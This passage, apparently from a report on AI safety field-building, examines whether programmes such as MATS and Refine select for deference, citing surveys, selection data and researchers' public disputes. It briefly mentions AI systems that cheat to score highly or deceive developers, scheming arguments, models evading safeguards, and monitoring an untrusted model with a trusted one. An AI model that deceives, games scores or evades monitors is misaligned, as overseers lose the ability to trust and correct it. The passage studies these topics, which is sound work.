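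The 23 seminars included researchers who disagree strongly about how to align AI, but nobody known mainly for doubting that AI could cause a catastrophe. So a participant could hear good objections to a mentor's agenda without hearing any to the field's central premise.

About a quarter of MATS participants had total control over the direction of their research, a quarter picked from a list or were given a project, and the rest were somewhere in between. At the end, participants rated how much MATS had improved their ability to revise a research direction independently (6.9 out of 10) and to develop a theory of change (5.9). One reported being more critical about "if what I'm doing fixes anything".

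People who credited their mentor with less of the programme's value were more likely to report getting better at theories of change. This is weak evidence that the measures worked. Talking to people other than the mentor may have helped, but those who already thought for themselves may have given their mentors less credit.

Disagreeing with a mentor could also hurt a participant's chances of continuing after the summer. MATS accepted 25 of the 33 people who applied to continue, based mainly on mentors' endorsements, grades for the research plan and outside funding. In its instructions for the plan, MATS tells participants that the mentor's assessment remains the primary criterion and that they should assume their mentor will read the plan. A participant who had come to doubt their mentor's threat model would have had to explain this to the person whose support they most needed.

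### Selecting people who already care

MATS kept one policy that works against independent judgment. It designed its outreach and selection to attract people motivated by reducing catastrophic risk from AI, and advertised mainly through word of mouth and the field's own forums, job boards and chat groups. MATS reasonably explained that it didn't want to train people who would go on to make AI more powerful. In the summer of 2023, mentors rated participants' motivation at 8.9 out of 10 on average, well above their ratings for technical skill, knowledge of the field or research judgment.

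In a 2024 talk, Ryan Kidd said MATS wasn't trying to recruit people who were completely unaware of the problem. Someone who considers a catastrophe unlikely also has little reason to apply, even if they would be excellent at finding flaws in arguments for one. The opposing speakers therefore address an audience that mostly accepted the premise before arriving, which limits what this and the other measures can do.

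One reader thought MATS was too worried about deference. The critics had complained that new recruits were both naive and too deferential, and the reader pointed out that these complaints conflict. Newcomers often have naive views because they learn from equally inexperienced friends instead of people who know more. If the field is making any progress, it will have more and more people worth learning from, and the reader wanted mentors willing to teach without feeling guilty about it.

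MATS replied that a programme has to avoid two failures. If nobody absorbs the experts' understanding, the field fills with overconfident beginners, so MATS selects people who can absorb it. If everyone defers to the experts, nobody questions the existing approaches, so MATS also adds debate and asks people to examine their assumptions.

This order makes sense, since newcomers have the most reason to defer. But a selector who looks for people who can quickly absorb a mentor's ideas will like both Bob and a brilliant independent thinker. The main programme also lasts only 10 to 12 weeks, so participants may still be absorbing their mentor's ideas when it ends.

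### Whether applicants should have to understand the risk or believe in it

By 2025, some people had the opposite complaint, that MATS was admitting strong programmers who had barely thought about the danger. One critic claimed that half of the participants couldn't really explain by the end why AI might be an existential risk. Someone who attended in both 2023 and 2025 thought this was "somewhat true", because they had met a few participants who seemed never to have considered the question. But they also thought most participants were very concerned, so half is probably too high.

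The former participant proposed a test that applicants would take without using the internet or an AI model. They would have to explain, for example, why training might lead a system to seek power, and why something smarter than people would be very dangerous, "or why not".

Others replied that someone can build excellent research tools without believing in existential risk, and that the field already had more good ideas than people able to carry them out. Defenders of stricter selection answered that MATS can't control what participants do afterwards, so participants' motivation is the best guarantee that they won't take their skills to a company racing to build AGI. During an earlier cohort, one of these defenders had worried that strong engineers were going from MATS into interpretability without being able to judge whether it was useful, and were deferring to a few senior researchers.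 This person thought the field would be meaningfully worse off if that had continued.

The words "or why not" matter because a test that gives full marks for a good argument that AI isn't very dangerous would select people who understand the issue, and Alice could pass it. But the former participant was also pessimistic about anyone who had not yet concluded that AI was existentially dangerous, and suggested selecting "people who already get it", which would select for agreement. The interpretability example supports testing for understanding, because the engineers couldn't evaluate the work, and believing more strongly in the risk wouldn't have fixed that.

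MATS has since tested the priorities of applicants to its summer 2026 programme by asking them to rank AI risks. It scored each answer from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched a reference ranking. MATS's unsigned analysis, *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, compares the scores of about 2,200 applicants with whether at least one stream later ranked them as someone it wanted.

| Applicants, by agreement with the reference ranking | Average score | Ranked by at least one stream |
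| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest fifth | 40.5 | 3.8% |
| Second fifth | 57.9 | 5.3% |
| Middle fifth | 69.7 | 8.4% |
| Fourth fifth | 81.2 | 10.5% |
| Highest fifth | 94.8 | 15.1% |

Applicants in the highest fifth were four times as likely to be wanted as those in the lowest. The top two fifths made up about 59% of the applicants the streams ranked. These are some of the most direct figures available on whether people who share the field's priorities get further in it.

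These results don't show that agreement itself helped, because experienced researchers probably know the usual order of priorities and are also better candidates. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* looked at applicants for experimental research who had reached the mentors. Adding the risk ranking to a combined score for research, technical and soft skills improved predictions only slightly for this group, and the improvement could have been due to chance. Much of the pattern had appeared at earlier stages.

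The score also can't distinguish people who quickly accepted the standard answer from people who thought carefully. Someone who memorised a standard list of AI risks the night before would outscore someone who had spent a year on the question and reached an unusual order. MATS (2026) recommends keeping the question as an effective screen that takes little effort to run. A programme could keep it and lose fewer independent thinkers by also asking applicants to defend the placement they expect others to dispute most.

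### What MATS does and reports now

MATS has grown a lot since 2023. By its autumn 2026 call for applications, it had 527 alumni and was moving to three programmes a year. It now covers seven tracks, including policy, biosecurity and founding new organisations. According to its advice for applicants, MATS still wants people who are "genuinely committed" to the cause and familiar with models of AI risk, but they don't need previous experience in AI safety.

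Some of the 2023 measures have lasted. In 2025, MATS still required research plans to include a threat model and a theory of change. After the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS decided that interpretability made up too much of its portfolio, and planned to reduce that share and set up an advisory board to help choose mentors. A broader portfolio may do more for independence than any slogan, because participants who defer to 15 different agendas won't all make the same mistake.

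MATS has also made a useful change to how it grants extensions, and by January 2026 it was combining the mentor's endorsement with a double-blind review of the participant's work. A participant who disagrees with their mentor now has a second reader with no stake in the mentor's agenda. But the endorsement still counts, and roughly three-quarters of participants continue, so the review may rarely decide the outcome.

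MATS mostly reports its results in terms of careers and publications. According to its website, 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. This is impressive as a measure of recruitment, but it doesn't distinguish between people who left because they examined the field's work and decided it was misguided and people who couldn't find a job.

In the programmes covered by MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, mentors rated participants on skill in their subject, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and "mission alignment". Reviewers had scored some applicants for "research independence" before they arrived, but none of the mentors' four ratings corresponds to that score. Adding a rating for independence might not help much, because MATS found that the four ratings largely reflect a single overall impression. A mentor who liked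 a participant's work would probably rate that participant as independent too.

### Refine and the search for unfamiliar ideas

In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), Adam Shimi argued that newcomers mentored by an established researcher also absorb that researcher's assumptions about what the problem is, and then find it hard to explore a very different approach. Conjecture, an AI safety company, hosted Shimi's alternative, a three-month incubator called Refine that aimed to produce researchers with radically different agendas.

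Shimi looked first for people who were "relentlessly resourceful", then for access to strange or unfamiliar ideas, and last for an understanding of alignment. This is nearly the opposite of selecting for agreement. Of the five people chosen, two already knew the field well, two had thought about the problem a lot by themselves, and one was a relative newcomer.

Participants began with two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and different ways of thinking about alignment. For the next ten weeks they proposed ideas, discussed each idea's assumptions and limits with Shimi, and either developed it or wrote it up and moved on. Shimi acted as a generalist who could criticise any approach without promoting one. Five established researchers agreed to assess at least some of the results.

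Shimi scored the programme 0 out of 5 on its own target in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from existing approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had moved to field-building, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment. All five said they would highly recommend the programme, and several alignment researchers thought participants had come to understand the problem deeply.

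Shimi first blamed the selection of participants, because Refine had advertised on the usual effective altruist and rationalist websites and chat groups. It therefore drew similar people and was never going to find a linguist or a sociologist. Most participants did well on the traits Shimi considered necessary for independent research, such as generating their own ideas and tolerating the difficulties of the work, but each needed to improve on at least one. Shimi also thought the programme should have spent more of its early weeks finding flaws in existing models of alignment.

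The result of 0 out of 5 is much weaker evidence than it looks. If each participant had a one-in-ten chance of producing a radically new agenda, which would be an excellent rate, a group of five would produce none 59% of the time. Refine also measured originality, which isn't the same as independence. A participant who examined every approach and chose an established one for good reasons would have counted as a failure.

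Shimi decided not to run another cohort of Refine, partly because he doubted its goal. Training people to find new directions leaves someone else to answer the hard question of what would actually solve alignment. Shimi also thought MATS was doing well and might adopt some of Refine's ideas. The decision left the field without a programme devoted to unfamiliar agendas, after a single attempt that had recruited from the usual places.

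PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety. It reports that its first fellowship had 20 fellows and 14 mentors. Shimi thought PIBBSS had attracted a more varied group but still struggled to reach the social sciences. For 2024, PIBBSS highlighted researchers who had moved into AI safety and the quality of their papers. It also planned to improve the balance of its research directions, which it described as its usual strength. None of these outcomes measures whether people from other disciplines kept their different ways of thinking once they joined.

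### Proposals for introductory courses

MATS and Refine are for people who have already chosen the field. A set of proposals from 2023 covered the reading groups and talks people attend before making that choice. The concern was that participants skim the readings, go along with the facilitator and leave believing a conclusion they couldn't explain. Many facilitators aren't experts themselves, and may say that researchers take the risk seriously without mentioning how widely experts disagree.

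One proposal was for facilitators to open the discussion by asking someone to summarise the argument, and to check whether participants could make a strong case for or against it. This would quickly catch someone like Bob. It would work less well if the facilitator had studied the subject for only 25 hours and couldn't tell a strong objection from a weak one. Participants also need to hear objections from people who hold them, since Nemeth found that assigned dissent broadened people's thinking less than sincere dissent did.

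Another was to read during the meetings, so that everyone has at least seen the argument they are discussing. MIT AI Alignment's autumn 2026 course takes a similar approach, with no reading assigned between meetings, though its organisers may have chosen this only because busy students don't do homework. A drawback is that people who do all their reading in meetings read only what the organisers have chosen, and may be less likely to look up a critic before the next meeting.

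The most ambitious proposal was that organisers should stop trying to persuade people in conversation and instead help motivated people apply for opportunities. This would remove a lot of pressure, but it could still filter for agreement, because motivated people will mostly be those who already agree. Dave's choice of whom to follow up with at Columbia had the same effect. To avoid this, organisers would also have to offer doubters something, such as a meeting with a researcher who could answer them.

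The proposals came with caveats. People may do useful work without their own view of why AI safety matters, and a course that stresses every uncertainty might leave participants confused and unable to act. Apart from MIT's reading policy, there is little evidence of whether university groups adopted the ideas. AI Safety UCI still presents its course as a first step towards a career in safety research, which doesn't rule out open discussion but suggests that successful participants are expected to pursue that career.

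### Rules for research instead of recruits

Even sceptical recruits may stop objecting if nobody rewards them for it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes a code of eight principles for researchers. The code calls for openness about methods and data, full reporting of failures, claims no stronger than the evidence, independent attempts to break important results, and a running record of uncertainties. Hostile review would become the default for safety claims, and people who found flaws would get rewards and career credit.

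The code governs research claims, so it wouldn't affect who enters the field or what they believe when they join. A paper could follow every principle and still rest on a threat model that its authors had copied from a mentor. The code could, however, make questioning a viable job. Navaie suggests that funders spend 5 to 10% of their safety research budgets on teams with credible plans for refuting prominent claims. A student like Alice could apply for one of those grants without having to agree first with the people she was criticising.

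Navaie's early evidence suggests that independent checks of alignment research are rare. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is so small that the true share could be as high as 28%, and only one person coded the papers.

The code's eighth principle calls for devil's advocates and audits by people from other disciplines, but the scoring guide replaces it with "decision relevance", which requires neither. A paper could therefore get full marks without the devil's advocate that the principle calls for. Navaie acknowledges that a laboratory adopting the code alone would bear burdens its competitors avoid, and proposes that conferences, funders or regulators require it. A trial comparing researchers who follow the code with a control group is still only a proposal.

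### Measuring independence before and after

None of these programmes has reported measuring participants' independent judgment both before and after training. MATS came closest in 2023, when participants rated their understanding of major research agendas at the start and end of the research phase. The average rating rose by 1.75 points on a ten-point scale, where 10 meant that a researcher from any major organisation would consider the participant fluent in its agenda. This is evidence that participants learned about the agendas, but MATS asked about independent work only at the end, so the ratings can't show whether they also avoided deferring.

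A programme could test fairly easily whether mentors influence their participants' views, by asking participants for the same estimates at the start and end. Suppose a mentor puts the chance that advanced AI will deceive its developers at 70%. Over ten weeks, the average estimate among the mentor's participants rises from 40% to 60%, while the average in other streams rises from 40% to 45%. The extra 15 points suggest that the mentor influenced the participants, though they chose this mentor and might already have been moving towards the mentor's view.

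Participants may also have moved towards the mentor's estimate because the mentor had good arguments. To check, the programme could ask participants at the start and end to write the strongest objection to the mentor's view, and have people from another stream grade the answers without knowing who wrote them or when. Participants who moved towards the mentor's estimate and wrote better objections at the end had probably learned something, but if they moved just as far and their objections got worse, the programme would have good reason to suspect deference. MATS already has graders and double-blind review, so it could try this with its next cohort.

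## Whether people who question dominant views enter, stay and gain influence

No programme has measured its participants' independence before and after training, but researchers' careers and public arguments provide other evidence. If intense recruiting selects for deference, we would expect later recruits to agree with one another more than earlier ones did, critics to leave the field or stay in junior posts, and agendas to change only when established leaders change their minds.

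All of this is hard to check. Nobody has compared deference among AI safety researchers who joined at different times. The critics who are easy to find are those who kept an audience, so a list of them will make criticism look safer than it is. Nearly every change of agenda will involve a leader changing their mind, since an agenda that no leader adopts hardly counts as a change. Who started the argument therefore matters more than whether a leader was persuaded.

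Individual cases also can't show how common it is to question dominant views. Roughly 1,100 people worked in the field in 2025, and someone could find four examples whether 1% of them (11 people) or 10% (110 people) had publicly challenged one of its main views.

### Rohin Shah at Google DeepMind

The most senior example is Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shah said he had seen no compelling argument that AI systems will end up with catastrophically misaligned goals by default. He thinks the usual arguments make this plausible, which is enough to justify working on it, but that all of them have significant holes if they are meant to show that it is likely. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, says most people working on AI safety disagree with Shah. (The 17 experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* were more divided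 than that.)

A common argument is that developers may accidentally train AI systems to deceive them, and Shah agrees that this could easily happen. But he expects developers to train systems on tasks that last a week or a month at most, which would naturally produce a system that cheats to get a high score within that time. Taking over the world only makes sense for a system with much longer-term goals. Shah knows of no argument that rules out deception carrying over from short tasks to long ones, but he doesn't think it should be the default prediction.

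Shah also doesn't find it very reassuring that current models are helpful and easy to steer, though many other optimists cite this in support of their view. His original worry was about systems whose reasoning people can't follow, and current systems aren't like that yet. Someone who had merely adopted an optimistic colleague's view would probably have used this argument too.

He held a similar view before he had the job. In 2019, when he was a doctoral student, he partly endorsed the case that AI will be safe by default (AI Impacts, *Conversation with Rohin Shah*). So years of open disagreement about the field's central threat model didn't keep him out of one of its most influential posts.

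But Shah entered in 2017, when only a few dozen people worked on the problem full time. He didn't come in through the recruiting that critics complain about, so his career is weak evidence about people who did.

His disagreement also suits an AI company, which has an obvious reason to prefer a head of safety who thinks fairly ordinary methods will probably work. Shah was speaking only for himself and reached his view long before his promotion, so there is no reason to doubt his sincerity. But a researcher who had concluded that nobody should build AGI would have been much less likely to want the post or get it.

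Even a leader who thinks independently may not need many recruits who do. Shah said that over the past year or two his team had come to need people who "want to do the obvious thing and land it" more than people who want to find the ideal approach and write a paper about it. That makes sense for a team with more ideas than it can carry out. But he also thinks such teams probably do more than anyone else to make AI systems safe in practice, so some of the field's most influential jobs now go to people chosen mainly for strengths other than independent thinking.

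### Critics who arrived later

Neel Nanda is a better test, because he came through a university group, a careers call and a year of internships. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, he nearly took a finance job in 2020, and later judged the research from his first safety internship "kind of useless" in its impact. He went on to work on interpretability at Anthropic under Chris Olah, one of the field's pioneers, and is now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind. In 2025 his team there reported on sparse autoencoders, then a very popular tool for breaking a model's internal activity into understandable parts. The team found that they did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and cut back its work on them.

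By then Nanda was a leader in interpretability, so this fits the prediction that agendas change when leaders change their minds. But he had become a leader within five years of finishing his first degree.

Two other researchers criticised interpretability from further outside it. Stephen Casper belonged to the AI safety circle at Harvard. Max Nadeau, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, learned practical machine learning with him there as a student. In 2023 Casper argued that interpretability research had produced very little that engineers could use. He is now an assistant professor at the Harvard Kennedy School. Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie, who helped to run AI safety bootcamps in France, published a long critique that year of nearly every argument for how interpretability would reduce risk from AI. He now heads the Center for AI Security (CeSIA). Neither had to leave the field, but both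 now hold posts where promotion doesn't depend on an interpretability team.

Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research after MATS, also became known for pointing out something the field had neglected. But he, Nanda, Casper and Ségerie all questioned how people were working on the risk, and none of them is known for rejecting the risk itself. That would be expected when recruiters look for people who are already worried about a catastrophe.

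A standard argument for expecting AI systems to scheme is that far more of their possible goals would lead to scheming than wouldn't. In 2024 Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that this provides no evidence that scheming is likely. Belrose had worked at FAR AI, a safety non-profit, and went on to lead interpretability research at EleutherAI, a group that develops AI openly. So someone could work in the field, reject one of its main arguments and still lead research, although EleutherAI wasn't primarily a safety organisation.

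Some critics leave publicly, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Public attention to AI risk surged in the following days, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #81*, and the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. Coxon probably gained more influence by leaving than most engineers ever have inside a company. But he left because he feared that AI could cause human extinction, so he rejected his employer's strategy while agreeing with the field's central concern.

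### Cremer's objection to hiring for agreement

In 2020, after five years' experience of effective altruism, Carla Zoe Cremer wrote that the movement's organisations liked to hire and fund people who were "value-aligned", but that she couldn't find a clear public definition of the term. Depending on the document, it could mean supporting EA, sharing a general worldview or working on the most important problems.

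She accepted that agreement makes a team faster, because people who share aims and methods don't have to keep debating them. But EA was trying to answer unsettled questions, including what a good long-term future would be. It was bound to make mistakes, and people who think alike tend to miss the same ones.

In Cremer's account, plenty of criticism gets through this filter. Arguing about details shows that someone can think critically, and it reassures the group that it corrects its mistakes. Objecting to a central assumption is riskier. If a newcomer thinks a respected leader has made a bad decision, colleagues may assume the newcomer has missed something. A forum full of disagreements is therefore weak evidence that people feel free to question central assumptions.

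In the surveys of moral views that Cremer cited, 81% of effective altruists in 2019 favoured consequentialism, roughly the view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong, compared with 23% of philosophers. She accepted that effective altruists might be right, but thought selection, shared reading or groupthink could also explain the gap. A commenter replied that a movement devoted to improving the world as much as possible will attract consequentialists. That seems the simplest explanation, and it involves selection but no deference.

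Cremer's testimony about people who left is harder to dismiss. Some readers of a draft said they shared her impressions, and that some people had left EA or never quite dared to join for the same reasons. Others agreed with her but had kept quiet for fear of losing respect or funding. Cremer gave no numbers, and people who agree with a critic are more likely to confide in her. Still, her testimony is among the few pieces of evidence that questioners stayed away because of how the movement treated disagreement.

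In the replies, one commenter agreed that people deferred to leaders without checking whether the leaders deserved it, and trusted other members' amateur investigations too much. But the commenter saw the people in EA who worked on the long-term future as an interest group for future generations. The commenter argued that such a group needed to be efficient more than it needed to represent everyone, and that nobody was asking it to decide humanity's future alone. Another commenter thought that deference was more common among less involved members, and that people closer to the research were more sceptical. MacAskill later said much the same about core researchers.

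A third commenter suggested that a young movement may need shared views and admired leaders to get started, and can rely on them less later. But the people who decide when to make that change will have got their jobs partly by agreeing. The preference for shared views has lasted; for example, MATS still has mentors rate participants on "mission alignment".

### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

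In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, who was leading GovAI, argued that people should defer to Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk no more than to those of anyone else who seemed smart and had spent a reasonable amount of time on the subject. Yudkowsky had developed many of the original arguments, but Garfinkel thought his record of making dramatic predictions with too much confidence cancelled this out. When Yudkowsky was young, for example, he had expected nanotechnology to kill everyone, probably within about a decade.

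He later admitted that he had picked the examples that came to mind first and hadn't done enough to show how the bad forecasts should weigh against the original ideas. But he stood by the distinction between having an idea first and judging it well. The first person to take seriously the theory that covid leaked from a laboratory isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it did. A pioneer may also be attached to the idea, or may have become a pioneer by accepting it before the evidence justified doing so.

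Richard Ngo downvoted the post, arguing that new ideas about AI risk were so rare and valuable that people should defer to Yudkowsky more than to almost anyone about which arguments to take seriously, though not about exact probabilities. He said that judging people by their mistakes rewards those who never say anything bold. It also favours people who report a consensus over those who report their own view, so everyone ends up deferring to people who are themselves deferring.

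Shah replied that exact probabilities matter a great deal to anyone who has to decide how to spend money. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at about 99.99%. On that view, preventing an extinction-level pandemic makes a difference in only one future in 10,000, because AI kills everyone in the rest. At 50%, it makes a difference in half of futures, so the same biosecurity project is worth 5,000 times as much.

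Ngo proposed instead dividing resources between a few coherent worldviews and spending each share according to that worldview's priorities. Yudkowsky's share would fund no pandemic work whether he was 90% or 99.99% sure of doom, so the exact figure would hardly matter. Shah thought this was reasonable but said the size of each share still mattered. Cutting one worldview's share from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of the budget, and Garfinkel's post was about whether Yudkowsky's share was too large.

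Ngo and Shah both questioned Yudkowsky's authority and thought he was overconfident. Well-known people in the field could evidently have this argument in public without anyone having to leave. It is less clear what newcomers learned from it. The exchange is long and technical, and readers who skimmed it could easily have adopted Ngo's or Shah's view of how much to defer to Yudkowsky instead of forming their own.

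### The statement against Anthropic

By November 2026, people in the field were openly attacking one another's strategies. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that such AI could escape human control. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the organiser's other charges, including that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause and had lobbied to weaken safety bills. Over 1,000 people signed within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

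Several signatories have long worked on AI safety, including Nate Soares of MIRI, Conjecture co-founder Connor Leahy, and Geoffrey Irving, who had just started a research non-profit. Casper and Ségerie also signed. Anthropic employs many people who came through the field's programmes, so this was a dispute within AI safety as well as an attack from outside. A community whose members all deferred to the same few leaders would be unlikely to split like this.

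Signatures are a poor measure of independent judgment, though. Each signatory endorsed a text that someone else had written, and visitors to the site saw a Nobel laureate's name before deciding whether to sign, so later signatories may have relied on earlier signatures rather than their own judgment. The signatories also had very different reasons. Accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, signed alongside campaigners for a pause, and many of the best-known signatories are mathematicians, lawyers and novelists who have never worked in AI safety.

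Declining to sign could take as much independence as signing. The statement criticises Anthropic for weakening its safety pledges. Before Anthropic's latest revision, Shah told 80,000 Hours that its early pledges were too strong, because researchers keep learning which measures are best. He said it was good that Anthropic had removed some of those pledges. Someone who had thought it through and agreed with him would have had a good reason not to sign.

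Most of the field's signatories run an organisation or have a university post. This might be because critics do well in AI safety, or because people wait until they have a secure position before criticising a company that could hire them or their students.

### Other reasons people might agree

Even if people in AI safety agree with one another or keep quiet more than they should, deferential recruits are only one possible cause, and the others would produce different patterns.

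| Explanation | Who should conform most |
| --- | --- |
| Recruiting selects for deference | People who entered through intense recruiting, wherever they work now |
| One dominant funder | People who depend on its grants, however they entered |
| Employers' interests | Company staff, mainly on questions that affect the company |
| A preference for tractable problems | People who need results soon, in what they work on more than in what they believe |
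| Convergence on evidence | Everyone who knows the evidence, until it changes |

### Money from one source

Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team has 11 staff and gave away over $150 million in 2025, about $14 million per person. It has funded MATS, BlueDot Impact, Constellation, 80,000 Hours, CEA and many university groups, so one team's opinion affects nearly every stage of the usual route into AI safety. A recruiter who thought the team was wrong about something important would have few other funders to turn to.

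The funder also hires from the programmes. After the workshop that brought him to the Bay Area, Nadeau worked as a teaching assistant and then an intern at Redwood Research, where he met Ajeya Cotra. By the time he graduated, she had offered him a job as a grantmaker. Catherine Brewer, who came through Oxford's EA group and two fellowships, also works for the funder. Both may be excellent at judging research, but if grantmakers come from the programmes they help to sustain, the field will probably have fewer people in charge who doubt that those programmes work.

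Still, funding doesn't seem to have produced agreement on everything. Asya Bergal argued for capacity-building partly because people in AI safety were much less excited about it than she and others at the largest funder were. She wouldn't have needed to argue for it if researchers simply followed that funder. Grants can also support someone with a new idea. A personal grant let Hobbhahn start safety research during his doctorate, and philanthropists provided the starting capital for Apollo.

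Cremer's account of people who kept quiet to protect their funding remains the best evidence for this explanation. It describes people hiding their disagreement rather than changing their minds, and a different recruiting pitch would not prevent that.

### What employers want

Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism has grown too close to AI companies. Employees have reasons to avoid criticising the company that pays them, especially if they own shares in it. OpenAI and Anthropic also had some departing staff sign non-disparagement agreements, and stopped only after public criticism.

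People may not speak openly even when their bosses agree with them. By late July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement about the pace of AI development. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed by name, yet 267 people (about 24%) signed anonymously. Some of them may just have wanted to avoid public attention.

About 90 people are named on the site of the statement against Anthropic, and none is listed as currently working at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Coefficient Giving, MATS, BlueDot, 80,000 Hours or CEA. This could be because money and employment keep people quiet, or because the people in those jobs sincerely think the statement is wrong. Many of them chose their jobs because they believe that working with AI companies reduces the risk.

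Companies can also produce agreement by choosing whose views to adopt. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) imagines a chief executive who consults two safety thinkers. One says that alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing to build AGI. The other has a view that, if read loosely, seems to allow racing. The company adopts the second view, or an even more convenient version of it, and carries on racing. Nobody in the story has to be dishonest or deferential, but a newcomer who takes the company's official view as a guide to expert opinion will be misled.

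### Problems that yield results

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, mainly wanted to explain why most of his colleagues were, in his opinion, working on easy problems instead of important ones. He described two newcomers who each spend a few months on a project. One chooses a hard problem, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. The other chooses an easier one, gets small but tangible results, and keeps his funding. Funders can tell whether someone has results much more easily than whether those results will matter.

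As an invented example, suppose 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and each year funders renew grants for 20% of those working on hard problems and 80% of those working on easy ones. After two years, 2 people are working on hard problems and 32 on easy ones, so 94% of those who remain have made the same choice. All of them could still be very independent thinkers. Wentworth acknowledged that his model doesn't show whether the easy problems are the wrong ones.

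He also thought that researchers shy away from a hard problem when they can't see where to start, and then find reasons to think an easier one is useful. Often they don't need a reason, because the people around them act as if the work obviously helps. This part of his explanation does involve deference.

Wentworth blamed EA's student groups for recruiting people with too little technical skill. He wanted recruits with about the skill of a physicist a few years past their doctorate, and thought they should form a mostly separate community. If he is right, making introductory courses friendlier to people who question dominant views wouldn't be enough, because those who can't make progress on the hard problems will also stop working on them.

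Two later reviewers of the post disagreed. One said that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS participants, that choosing tractable problems is often correct, and that he was mostly complaining that other people didn't share his taste for theory. The other praised his account of flinching and his criticism of the recruiting pipeline. Wentworth had held up one conference as a good example, but one of its organisers felt uneasy about this and called blanket dismissals of mainstream research silly. Another researcher agreed with Wentworth that most mainstream work avoided the hard problems, but said that MIRI had suffered from its own echo chamber. People who prefer difficult theory can therefore still defer to a founder.

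A wider survey also suggests that practical constraints shape what people study and can lead a field to neglect a method most of its members value. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about research that collects data directly from people. Respondents generally valued such research, but said the main obstacle was a lack of time, money and access to participants. Many also reported tension with mentors or institutions, which could involve pressure to conform.

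### Agreement that follows the evidence

People may also agree because they have looked at the same evidence and drawn the right conclusion. Shah gave an example of people in the field changing their minds. A few years ago, they liked the idea of including more alignment research in the text that models learn from, so that the models could help with alignment. Now the more common view is that developers should remove it, because it might teach a model to imitate a malicious AI or help a misaligned one evade safeguards. This change is easier to explain if people respond to arguments than if they only repeat what they learned when they joined, though followers will also change their minds if their leaders do.

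Shah also said that Redwood Research, a small non-profit, had strongly influenced how he thinks about monitoring AI systems that might be misaligned. His team had always planned to monitor its models, but Redwood supplied a way to test how well this would work, using a weaker trusted model to check a stronger untrusted one. This is a case of a leader changing his mind because of an argument from outside his company.

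Other agreement is harder to credit to evidence. In an interview with Reed (2026), Irving said that the leading AI companies have broadly similar plans for keeping superintelligence under control. Irving thought the plans could work, but that nobody had a strong argument that they would. If so, the evidence can't have forced the companies to choose similar plans. They may have copied one another, or be using the only methods developed so far. Irving's new non-profit, Resolution, is pursuing a range of neglected approaches, which would be good work for people who doubt the standard plan.

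Finally, some of the agreement comes from where people draw the field's boundary. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes a common division between alignment researchers, who generally think that people could eventually build AI systems they can't control, and AI ethics researchers, who mostly consider this very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Critics on the ethics side call the alignment community homogeneous and complain that it is better at recruiting students. Bristow and colleagues argue that both camps are stereotypes and that each contains a lot of disagreement. But a student who doubts that AI could escape human control can study AI's harms in AI ethics without ever joining an AI safety group. Surveys of AI safety researchers would then find few people who share those doubts, even if nobody had discouraged the student from joining.
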